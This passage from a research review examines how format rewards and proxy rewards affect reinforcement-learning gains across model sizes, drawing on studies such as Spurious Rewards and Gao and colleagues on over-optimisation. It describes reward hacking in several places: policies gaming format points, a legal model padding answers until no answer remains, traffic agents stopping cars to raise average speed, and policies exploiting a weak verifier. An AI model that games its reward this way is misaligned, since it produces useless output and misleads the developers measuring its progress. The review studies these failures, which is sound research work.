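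A base model with 3 billion parameters failed in the same way. In the main *COPO* experiments, an instruction-tuned model of that size did learn, improving from 48.4% to 55.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, after about 60 steps of ordinary GRPO. But that run rewarded only correctness, so the two runs differ in both the starting model and the reward.

Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning cannot directly teach small models that lack the ability to follow instructions. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, provide a counterexample. They trained ten base models from several families on school and competition mathematics, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and nothing for format. Every model improved. Average accuracy over six benchmarks changed as follows for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models:

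| Base model | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.1% | 20.9% | 8.8 points |
| 1.5B | 18.5% | 36.1% | 17.6 points |
| 7B | 40.3% | 55.2% | 14.9 points |
| 14B | 43.2% | 56.8% | 13.6 points |
| 32B | 45.9% | 61.9% | 16.0 points |

The smallest model is the same 0.5-billion-parameter base model that made no progress in the *COPO* run. It gained least here, but it did learn to answer more questions correctly. The improvement can't be attributed solely to removing the format reward, because Zeng and colleagues also used simpler prompts for their smaller models and matched the difficulty of the questions to each model's ability. They found that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model broke down when trained on problems that were too hard for it. The *COPO* base models may have failed for the same reason, regardless of the format reward's effect.

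Instruction tuning doesn't guarantee that a model will follow a particular layout. The CRAFT models were all instruction-tuned, yet before training the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions followed the four longer templates at most about 2% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter version followed them between 62% and 99% of the time. But it followed the answer-only template just 15% of the time, less often than the 3-billion-parameter version, because it tended to write the answer without tags.

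Models of equal size can differ just as much. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, asked two instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter models to put their reasoning and answers to medical questions in separate tagged fields. They counted an output as a violation if it gave away the answer in place of reasoning or put too much text before the reasoning field. Before any further training, the violation rate was 3% for Meta's Llama 3.2 and 60% for Qwen2.5. The test had only 200 questions, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Someone comparing a small model from one family with a large model from another could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of scale.

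Supervised training on worked examples is the usual way to prepare a base model that doesn't follow instructions. It teaches the format, but if the examples also teach a narrow way of solving problems, it can lower the accuracy the model later reaches through reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues gave a 24-billion-parameter base model 100 or 500 steps of supervised training before reinforcement learning. Both versions started with higher accuracy than the untouched base model but reached a lower peak, and the version with 500 steps did worse than the one with 100. The examples contained short solutions, and the models trained on them were less likely to develop habits such as checking their work.

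### When a format reward lowers accuracy

Zeng and colleagues also tested for a real trade-off by changing only the format rule. They trained two base models with the correctness-only reward and again with a reward of −1 for any response that broke the required format, such as one that left the final answer outside a box.

Llama 3.1 8B collapsed under the penalty, with responses that quickly grew longer but no more accurate. With the correctness-only reward, its average accuracy rose from 10.6% to 22.0%. Zeng and colleagues explain that many base models can't follow the format reliably at first, so the penalty discourages correct solutions along with wrong ones. As the previous section showed, a correct answer outside the box scores lower than a wrong one inside it under this kind of penalty.

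Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy declined and its responses became much shorter. Few of its early attempts broke the format, so the penalty on them can't explain this. The shortening suggests that the length limit may be responsible. A long solution is more likely to hit the limit before it reaches the box, and under this reward an unfinished response scores −1, while a finished wrong one scores 0. Training would then favor short solutions, even where more working would have helped. Zeng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

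Rewarding format reduced accuracy in both models. But these runs provide little evidence about the effect of scale, because the two models are almost the same size and come from different families, and Zeng and colleagues did not report the penalty's effect on their 0.5-, 14- or 32-billion-parameter models. The runs compare a base model that could already follow the format with one that couldn't.

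A milder format reward can help if it comes at the right time. In *CLGRPO*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise which of eight emotions an image conveys. They first used supervised training on reasoning written by larger models, then applied the format and accuracy rewards together. The format reward kept fluctuating and never reached 100%. They argue that the model was sometimes learning from differences in layout rather than differences in correctness.

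To fix this, they trained on the format reward alone for ten iterations before adding the accuracy reward. Accuracy barely changed during the format-only stage, going from 73.4% to 73.3%. It rose to 80.3% in the next stage, compared with 75.0% when they skipped the format-only stage. Once every answer in a group has the right format, differences in reward depend only on correctness.

This comparison isolates the effect of adding a short format stage, but not the effect of having a format reward at all. A gain of more than five points from ten iterations is surprisingly large, and Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs. They didn't have the computing resources to test larger models, so the result doesn't show that small models need this stage more than larger ones do.

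Another pair of their runs looks more like a trade-off. Without the initial supervised training, the model reached 79.8% accuracy when trained with reinforcement learning to give only the emotion, and 74.1% when it also had to write structured reasoning. Only the second run had a format reward, but the runs also used different training data, and the second required much longer outputs. The lower accuracy could therefore come from the required reasoning rather than the format reward.

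### When the highest reward and the highest accuracy come apart

Format points can also distort comparisons between models. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, trained models with 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The largest model earned the highest reward, but the smallest had the highest accuracy.

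The reward gave 2 points for a correct answer and up to 1.7 more for having the required tags, following the expected structure, containing a number, and leaving neither the reasoning nor the answer blank. A model that got 60% of the problems right and earned all of the extra points would average 2.9 points, more than the 2.45 averaged by a model that got 80% right but earned only half of the extra points.

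The more accurate model also had trouble staying within the 512-token limit. Its outputs averaged 450 to 500 tokens, while those of the other two models averaged 150 to 180. An output cut off at the limit loses its closing tags and perhaps its answer. On programming problems, the same model rarely used the required tags and often exceeded the limit, but it improved more consistently than the others across three benchmarks.

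Size, model family and previous training all vary together in these runs, and no run removes the format points, so the results are not evidence that smaller models are less influenced by those points or learn mathematics better. DeepSeek had already trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on material from its large reasoning model, which probably explains that model's long outputs. Before the new training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 71% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 12% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 15% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

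The mismatch also depends on the task. On multiple-choice science questions, where a response could earn up to 1.5 points for format and for choosing a valid option, the three models ranked in the same order by reward and by accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter model came first and the 1.5-billion-parameter model last.

In one programming experiment with the 4-billion-parameter model, Ghosh and colleagues raised the reward for passing every test from 1 point to 2 and left the points for tags, valid syntax and non-trivial code unchanged. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose slightly on all three benchmarks, from 32.9% to 33.6%, from 10.1% to 10.4%, and from 2.8% to 3.2%. On the second and third benchmarks, the gains are smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the original training. With five attempts per problem, results on those two benchmarks were slightly worse.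 If the other points had been holding this model back, doubling the reward for correct programs should have made a clearer difference.

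## How much of the accuracy gained under a format reward is only formatting?

Across experiments, formatting accounts for anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the gain. The share depends on the program that reads the answers, how the model wrote its answers before training, and the model's family. Model size matters mainly because larger models often follow the required format from the start, so they have less to gain from learning it.

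### How learning a layout can look like learning mathematics

Most graders use an answer extractor, a program that finds the final answer in a model's output and compares it with the reference. A strict extractor reads only one place, such as a box, and counts a correct answer anywhere else as wrong. A flexible extractor also accepts answers stated in the text, for example after "the answer is".

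Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right and boxes half of its answers, whether or not they are right. Its strict accuracy, which counts only correct answers that are boxed, is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. If training then raises format compliance to 95% without changing any answers, strict accuracy nearly doubles to 57%. Accuracy would be 60% both times if measured with a flexible extractor or among the boxed answers alone.

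Now suppose a larger model gets 80% of questions right, and training raises its compliance from 90% to 95%, so its strict accuracy rises from 72% to 76%. A developer would see a gain of 27 points for the small model and 4 for the large one, and might conclude that reinforcement learning teaches small models more, although neither model got better at solving the questions.

Real models probably don't box answers at random. If the small model was initially right on 70% of its boxed answers and 50% of the others, it would still be right 60% of the time overall. But once it boxed 95% of its answers, accuracy among the boxed ones would fall to about 61%, with no loss of ability. Accuracy among compliant outputs can also mislead, because training changes which outputs comply.

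### Scoring the same outputs twice

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured the effect in released models, using base models and versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. It scored every output with extractors from public evaluation code, and again with a single extractor that reads an answer in the box or in the text. The main tests were multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and science, which the mathematics rewards did not cover.

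Across four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, the average gain from reinforcement learning was 22.5 points when measured with the public extractors and 4.0 points when measured with Lyu's extractor on the same outputs. By this comparison, formatting accounts for 82% of the gain. The trained models put their answers in the box more often than the base models, which had mostly stated them in the text. When Lyu replaced the extractor with language models that read whole responses, formatting accounted for 77% of the gain.

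The measured gain depends heavily on the extractor. On one set of outputs from a single pair, two strict extractors showed a gain of 30.6 points and Lyu's showed 9.8. A third public extractor, which also picks up letters from the text, showed 1.0. A fourth, which expects a line beginning "Answer:", showed a loss of 1.8.

On free-form mathematics, Lyu found almost no format gain with strict extractors, because both the base and the trained models boxed 96% to 97% of the answers that Lyu's extractor could read. This gives some support to the mathematics gains that Zeng and colleagues reported, since three of the four base and trained pairs came from their release, though Lyu did not repeat their evaluation.

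Lyu also tested a 32-billion-parameter base model and its trained version, and format accounted for only 2.1% of the gain (95% interval −18.5% to 19.9%). The base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked to, so it had little format left to learn. This is consistent with format gains shrinking as models get larger. But it is only one pair, and its developers used a different training recipe, under which the trained model rarely boxed an answer unless the prompt asked for it. Lyu had no usable result for smaller models because almost all of the 1.5-billion-parameter base model's outputs hit the length limit.

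### Rewarding the format and nothing else

Another approach is to train a second copy of the model with a reward for format alone. If this format-only control improves as much as a model rewarded for correct answers, rewarding correctness contributed little.

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, did this at three sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra mathematical pretraining, and in three other families. The format reward was 1 if the output contained a well-formed mathematical answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on MATH-500 was:

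| Starting model | Before training | Correctness reward | Format reward only | Format-only gain as a share of the correctness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 32.4% | 66.8% | 63.0% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 50.8% | 74.6% | 72.6% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 76.2% | 80.6% | 80.4% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained on mathematics | 31.0% | 64.6% | 59.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 1.0% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 123% |
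| Mathstral 7B (Mistral) | 51.4% | 61.8% | 52.0% | 6% |

Within the Qwen family, the accuracy gain from rewarding format alone fell from 30.6 points in the smallest model to 4.2 in the largest. The gain from rewarding correctness fell just as steeply, so the share of it that the format reward recovered hardly changed. That share varied much more between families, from 6% to more than 100% among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-Math's starting accuracy of 1% probably reflects the prompt more than the model's mathematical ability, since Xin and colleagues used a Qwen template for every model.

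The measured benefit of rewarding correct answers also depends on when the runs are compared. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the format-only and correctness rewards produced nearly the same accuracy for the first 15 steps, which accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. After that, the format-only run barely improved, even after 100 steps, while accuracy in the correctness run kept rising slowly.

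The gains are far smaller in models that have already had instruction tuning. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, proposed rewarding a model for being confident in its own output, and trained format-only controls to check that the improvement wasn't just formatting. They used six instruction-tuned models on five benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, the format-only gains were:

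| Instruction-tuned model | Format-only gain | Gain from the confidence reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.6 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 2.2 points | 4.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 4.6 points | 7.1 points |
| Mistral 7B | 1.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 points | 6.4 points |

Here the larger Qwen models gained slightly more from the format reward than the smaller ones, the opposite of what Xin and colleagues found. I would not call that a trend. Half of the Qwen2.5-Math 7B model's gain comes from one set of multiple-choice science questions.

 

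On GSM8K, the only benchmark where they trained and tested on different questions, no model gained more than 1.2 points from format alone.

Instruction tuning makes a bigger difference than size in these results. Xin and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math base model with a format reward, and its MATH-500 score rose 30.6 points from 32.4%. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version with a format reward, and its score rose 1.2 points from 74.4%. The training settings differed, but the instruction-tuned model started with a much higher score, so it had much less to gain from format.

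A format reward can even raise one measure of accuracy and lower another. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on counting problems, with a flexible scoring rule that accepts the last whole number anywhere in the output if it finds no answer line or box. The results on 300 test problems were:

| | Most likely output | Average of eight random samples |
|---|---|---|
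| Before training | 67.3% | 42.5% |
| Format reward only | 63.7% | 60.3% |
| Correctness reward | 78.7% | between 70% and 77% across the correctness-trained runs |

The model seems to have learned a great deal from the format reward when its outputs are sampled randomly, but its most likely outputs are no more accurate than before. Their small drop in accuracy is within what a single run could produce by chance.

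Better formatting explains only part of the 18-point rise in sampled accuracy. Before training, 77% of the samples had an answer line. Accuracy among those samples was at most 55%, the figure if every other sample was wrong. Extending that rate to 99% of samples would give just under 55% overall. The other five or six points may have come from training making the samples less random, and so closer to the model's most likely output, which was already more accurate.

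### When a format reward changes the reasoning

A control run that rewards only format shows how much accuracy a model can gain without feedback on correctness. Some of that gain may come from more than formatting, because a format reward can also change how the model solves problems.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, rewarded Qwen2.5-Math 7B for any response with something in a box. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 under a correctness reward. Before training, the model wrote Python-style code, without running it, in 65% of its solutions, and those solutions were more accurate than the rest. Under the format reward, that share rose to around 90%. When Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to responses without Python, accuracy no longer improved. Much of the gain therefore came from the model using code more often, rather than from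 formatting.

The same format reward lowered accuracy in a model from another family, an instruction-tuned OLMo2 with 7 billion parameters. The model attempted code in 98% of its solutions, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its solutions without code. Excluding Python from the rewarded responses turned the loss into a gain of 8.9 points.

The better-known result in *Spurious Rewards* is a gain of 21.4 points from rewards assigned at random. Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the policy, and argue that it favours habits the model already has. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists two rival explanations. Stronger models may improve for reasons unrelated to clipping, or the model may have seen the test questions in pretraining, which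 is called contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math 7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the baselines instead. They examined seven papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported lower starting scores than official or standardised evaluations of the same models, in part because of answer formats and parsing.

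Clipping matters less for format rewards, which carry information about the output. Xin and colleagues rewarded format and length and still saw large gains with clipping switched off. Contamination and low starting scores are more serious problems, since both could make a format reward appear to teach mathematics. They could also distort comparisons between model sizes if larger models have memorized more test questions. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models tended to benefit less from uninformative rewards, and suggest that larger models retain more from pretraining that such rewards can bring out. This is difficult to check in other model families with the existing evidence, because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model.

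### A gain too large for format to explain

Small models can also make gains that better formatting does not explain. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play Tic-Tac-Toe, rewarding both the required tags and the moves. As a control, they forced the untrained models to produce the same template by restricting which tokens they could write. The untrained models chose a best move 0.4% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 27% to 76% for the models trained with GRPO.

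The control rules out the tags as the main cause, but some of the gain may still come from learning the required move numbering, which used 1 to 9 for one player and 10 to 18 for the other. In positions with at least five options, a player choosing at random among legal moves would find a best move 39% of the time. The untrained models did far worse, which suggests that they often failed to name a legal move. After training, the best model reached 64% in those positions, so it had learned more than the numbering.

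### When the answers disappear

Format can also make a model look less capable than it is. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward took no account of whether the answer was correct, or even present. On 320 test questions, the results were:

| | Before training | After training |
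|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 55.6% | 65.7% |

The drop in accuracy is entirely explained by the drop in compliance. The reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, but the model could write only 256 tokens. Its responses grew until they reached that limit, leaving no room for the answer, which had to come last. This is reward hacking, since the model got a higher reward for writing responses that were useless to the reader, but it doesn't show that the model had become worse at legal reasoning.

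It also does not show that the model's reasoning survived intact. The 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers, so its 95% interval runs from 49% to 79%, and those questions may have been easier. On a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy among answered questions fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but the second figure is one correct answer out of five. The model also started close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it had little ability to lose. Sahoo and Shenk suggest retesting the trained model with a higher length limit to see whether it still reaches an answer when it has room.

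### What a fair comparison by size needs

A fair comparison would score each model's outputs before and after training with both a strict and a flexible extractor. The difference between the accuracy gains under the two extractors estimates how much of the improvement is only formatting. Flexible extractors can make mistakes too. In a pilot with a Llama model, Lyu's flexible extractor showed a loss of 19 points because training had moved the answers to places it didn't read. Researchers should therefore also report how often each extractor finds an answer.

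Each model size also needs a format-only control that starts from the same checkpoint and runs for the same number of steps. Without one, a researcher can't tell whether a gain under the flexible extractor depended on feedback about correctness. Gupta and Joshi recommend such controls, along with tests on more than one model family and on questions written after the models' pretraining.

The third measurement is accuracy among compliant outputs, reported next to the compliance rate. Training can change which questions the model answers, and comparing the same questions before and after training would reduce the resulting distortion. But if compliance is as low as in *Better Call Reward*, too few answers remain for a reliable comparison.

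None of these experiments combines all three measurements across several model sizes. The first measurement needs only stored outputs and no new training. It could also show whether the smallest CRAFT model's answers were really all wrong.

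## Do larger models over-optimise a proxy more?

The two foundational studies, both from 2022, reached different results. Pan and colleagues trained neural networks on flawed rewards in simulated tasks such as traffic control, and the larger networks often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Gao and colleagues trained language models against a fixed reward model, and a policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. Later tests on language models mostly agree with Gao and colleagues. In the main exception, from October 2026, the result depends on which kind of judge supplies the reward.

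### Small networks and hand-written rewards

Pan and colleagues built nine proxy rewards across four simulated environments. In the traffic environment, the policy controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. In the COVID environment, it tightens or loosens social-distancing rules in response to daily test results. In the glucose environment, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

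Each proxy departs from the true reward in one of three ways:

- misweighting, where the proxy counts the right things but gives one of them the wrong weight;
- an ontological error, where it uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of average commute time;
- a scope error, where it measures only part of the system, such as speeds near a merge.

Pan and colleagues varied the width and depth of the networks until the largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment. The results were:

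| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
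| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting instead of points | Ontological | No | |
| Glucose | Measures health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell as model size increased for five of the nine proxies. These were only one of the four misweighted proxies, but three of the four ontological ones and the single scope error. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible because a proxy that gives a goal too little weight still rewards some progress towards it.

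Pan and colleagues call the four sudden falls phase transitions. In the clearest one, cars merge onto a highway and the proxy rewards average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge by slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their own cars so that they never merged. Average speed rose because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, but the stopped cars made the average commute much longer. This would have been hard to predict from the smaller networks' behaviour.

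Some of the other falls in true reward are less obviously reward hacking. In the COVID task, the larger policy imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This policy counts as worse only because the true reward includes a political penalty for acting before the public sees signs of an outbreak. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, their treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues take the view of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but many patients would prefer the treatment from the larger networks.

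In Riverraid, larger networks scored higher on both the proxy and the true reward. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered more skilfully, so they survived longer and collected more points for passing checkpoints. Greater skill mostly raised both rewards, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting.

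A designer could not have spotted the bad proxies by checking whether they correlated with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation early in training and again at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. It was lower at the later checkpoint but still positive in most cases, including some where the true reward fell as models got larger. Only the proxy that rewarded speed at the merge had a negative correlation.

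Other kinds of capability had similar effects. When traffic policies could control acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. More COVID testing, which gave the policy better information, slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, with the proxy that underweighted smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward. Longer training raised it at first and then lowered it.

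### One reward model and two language models

Gao and colleagues started with GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human-written answers to a broad range of instructions. To compare policy sizes, they kept the proxy reward model at 12 million parameters and scored the results with their much larger gold model.

They optimised against the proxy using PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling. PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm, an older relative of GRPO, that trains an extra network to estimate the expected reward. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy generates $n$ answers and the user receives the one with the highest proxy score. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged but changes the distribution of answers that users see. The new distribution's KL divergence from the original is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

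In one of their examples, the question is what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples from the 1.2-billion-parameter policy, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With 100 samples, it was an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With 30,000 samples, it was an answer about a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. Gold scores are sometimes wrong too, and the trend is clear only as an average over many questions.

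### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe the average gold reward. They define $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and initial policies, and measure the gold reward $R$ relative to the initial policy, so that $R(0) = 0$. The formulas are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

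where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. In both formulas, $\alpha$ determines how much the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how strongly further optimisation pulls it down.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak and its height are

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

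For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

Past its peak, the gold reward eventually drops back to its starting level. In best-of-$n$, this happens at twice the distance at which it peaks, or four times the KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, it happens at $e$ times the distance at which it peaks, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

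With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ for both methods, $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$ and $\beta = 0.4$ for reinforcement learning, the formulas give:

| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.3 | 20.1 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL divergence where the gain is gone | 25 | 148 |

In this example, best-of-$n$ would give the best answers with about 1,400 samples. A developer using reinforcement learning would do best to stop at a KL divergence of about 20. At a divergence of 100, more than half of the peak gain would be lost, even though the proxy reward would probably still be rising.

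Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results well up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

Gao and colleagues relate the two constants, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to different kinds of proxy error. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random noise, and the gold reward and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, so each extra proxy point corresponds to half a gold point on average. Gao and colleagues connect this shortfall with $\alpha$. Such noise makes the proxy gain larger than the real one, but it can't make the gold reward fall. The gold reward falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy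 moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the $\beta$ term to failures of this kind.

### What changed with the size of the policy

If the larger policy had exploited the reward model more efficiently, its gold reward should have peaked at a smaller KL divergence. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, this shift could be easy to see. In the worked example, raising $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 7.4.

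Gao and colleagues saw no such shift. The 1.2- and 6-billion-parameter policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between their proxy and gold scores. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. In the formula, a smaller maximum gain at the same KL divergence means that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are smaller by the same factor. For instance, values of 0.8 and 0.32 keep the peak at a KL divergence of 20 but reduce the gain from 1.79 to 1.43.

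The same gap between proxy and gold scores can do more harm when the policy has improved less. Suppose that optimisation raises a small policy's proxy score by 1.6 points and its gold score by 1.0, and raises a large policy's scores by 1.4 and 0.8. The gap grows by 0.6 points for both, which is 38% of the small policy's apparent improvement and 43% of the large one's. A developer who trusted the proxy would overestimate the large policy's progress by a bigger proportion.

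The 6-billion-parameter policy also moved a shorter distance in the same number of steps, so comparing policies at a fixed step could have made it look safer than it is.

Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to over-optimise faster, but it did not. They tentatively suggest that reinforcement learning on a reward model mostly reweights the answers that a policy already gives. A larger policy would then start with a better imitation of the human-written answers, but the reweighting would work the same way as in a smaller one.

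The evidence for this result is thin. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and in a post about the paper they describe the finding as "very preliminary evidence". They got similar results when they repeated the comparison with a proxy of 3 billion parameters. The 2022 version of the paper also has a footnote about contradictory internal findings. The footnote concerns the result that larger reward models need about as many comparisons as smaller ones before they do noticeably better than chance, though readers could easily mistake it for a warning about policy size. The 2023 conference version omits the internal findings.

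They also expected their formulas to break down for more capable models. None of their policies could actively manipulate a reward model, and they warned against extrapolating to policies that can.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on pairs of answers, with one marked as better, without using a separate reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference model. The policy in effect serves as its own reward model. The implicit reward for an answer is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

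Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether over-optimisation also occurs with direct alignment algorithms. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three of these algorithms and seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy close to the reference model. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

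All three algorithms over-optimised. As the policies moved further from the reference model, the win rate rose and then fell. With loose constraints, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data.

Here the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, did worst. At the same settings, it moved much further from the reference model, reached lower win rates, and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less, and hardly at all with IPO, one of the algorithms.

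Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well the length of an answer predicted its implicit reward in each model. Length explained far more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones, and more in models held close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little room to change, relies on simple features that happen to go with good answers. Length is only part of the problem, though, because the 2.8-billion-parameter model still over-optimised when they added a correction for length to its training.

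Over-optimisation can happen without a separate reward model because preference data constrain only the answers they contain. Rafailov and colleagues give an example in which a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy gives these two answers equal probability. A policy that gives each of them 50% achieves this, but so does a policy that always writes the third answer, which nobody has rated.

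These results look like the opposite of what Pan and colleagues found, and more favourable to large models than what Gao and colleagues found, but the improvement with size may come entirely from a better reward model. In a direct alignment algorithm, the policy and the reward model are the same network, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are harder to over-optimise. The experiment therefore can't show how a larger policy would behave against a fixed reward model.

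Rafailov and colleagues also fitted the reinforcement-learning formula from Gao and colleagues to their win rates. It had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, which is the shape of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The rise and fall in win rate is well supported, but the data don't favour the reinforcement-learning formula over the best-of-$n$ one.

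### Later tests with a fixed scorer

Later studies have trained policies of several sizes against the same scorer, as Gao and colleagues did. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies with 9 to 200 billion parameters against a 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average gain on mathematics, programming and science benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. The gain also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200 billion parameters.

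This confirms that larger policies gain less, over a much wider range of sizes than Gao and colleagues covered. It doesn't show whether larger policies over-optimise more or less. Hou and colleagues suggest that errors in the reward model may cause the poor scaling, but larger policies also start with higher scores and so have less room to improve. Hou and colleagues saw rewards keep rising after benchmark results levelled off, but they report this for training in general, not by policy size. They also don't compare the proxy-gold gap, or the KL divergence at the peak, across sizes.

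*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matches the original comparison more closely. It trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. A weak verifier, GPT-4o mini, checked each answer against a list of criteria and gave credit for each one it judged to be met. A panel of reference judges provided the gold measure. The three policies ended with similar rewards from the weak verifier, but the larger ones got higher scores from the panel.

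The paper also tracked the criteria that the weak verifier had newly begun to credit and measured the share that the panel rejected. That share grew at a comparable rate at all three sizes. Larger policies were better at the task, but they picked up undeserved credit about as readily as smaller ones, as Gao and colleagues would predict. The paper concludes that exploitation of its weak verifier isn't limited to small models.

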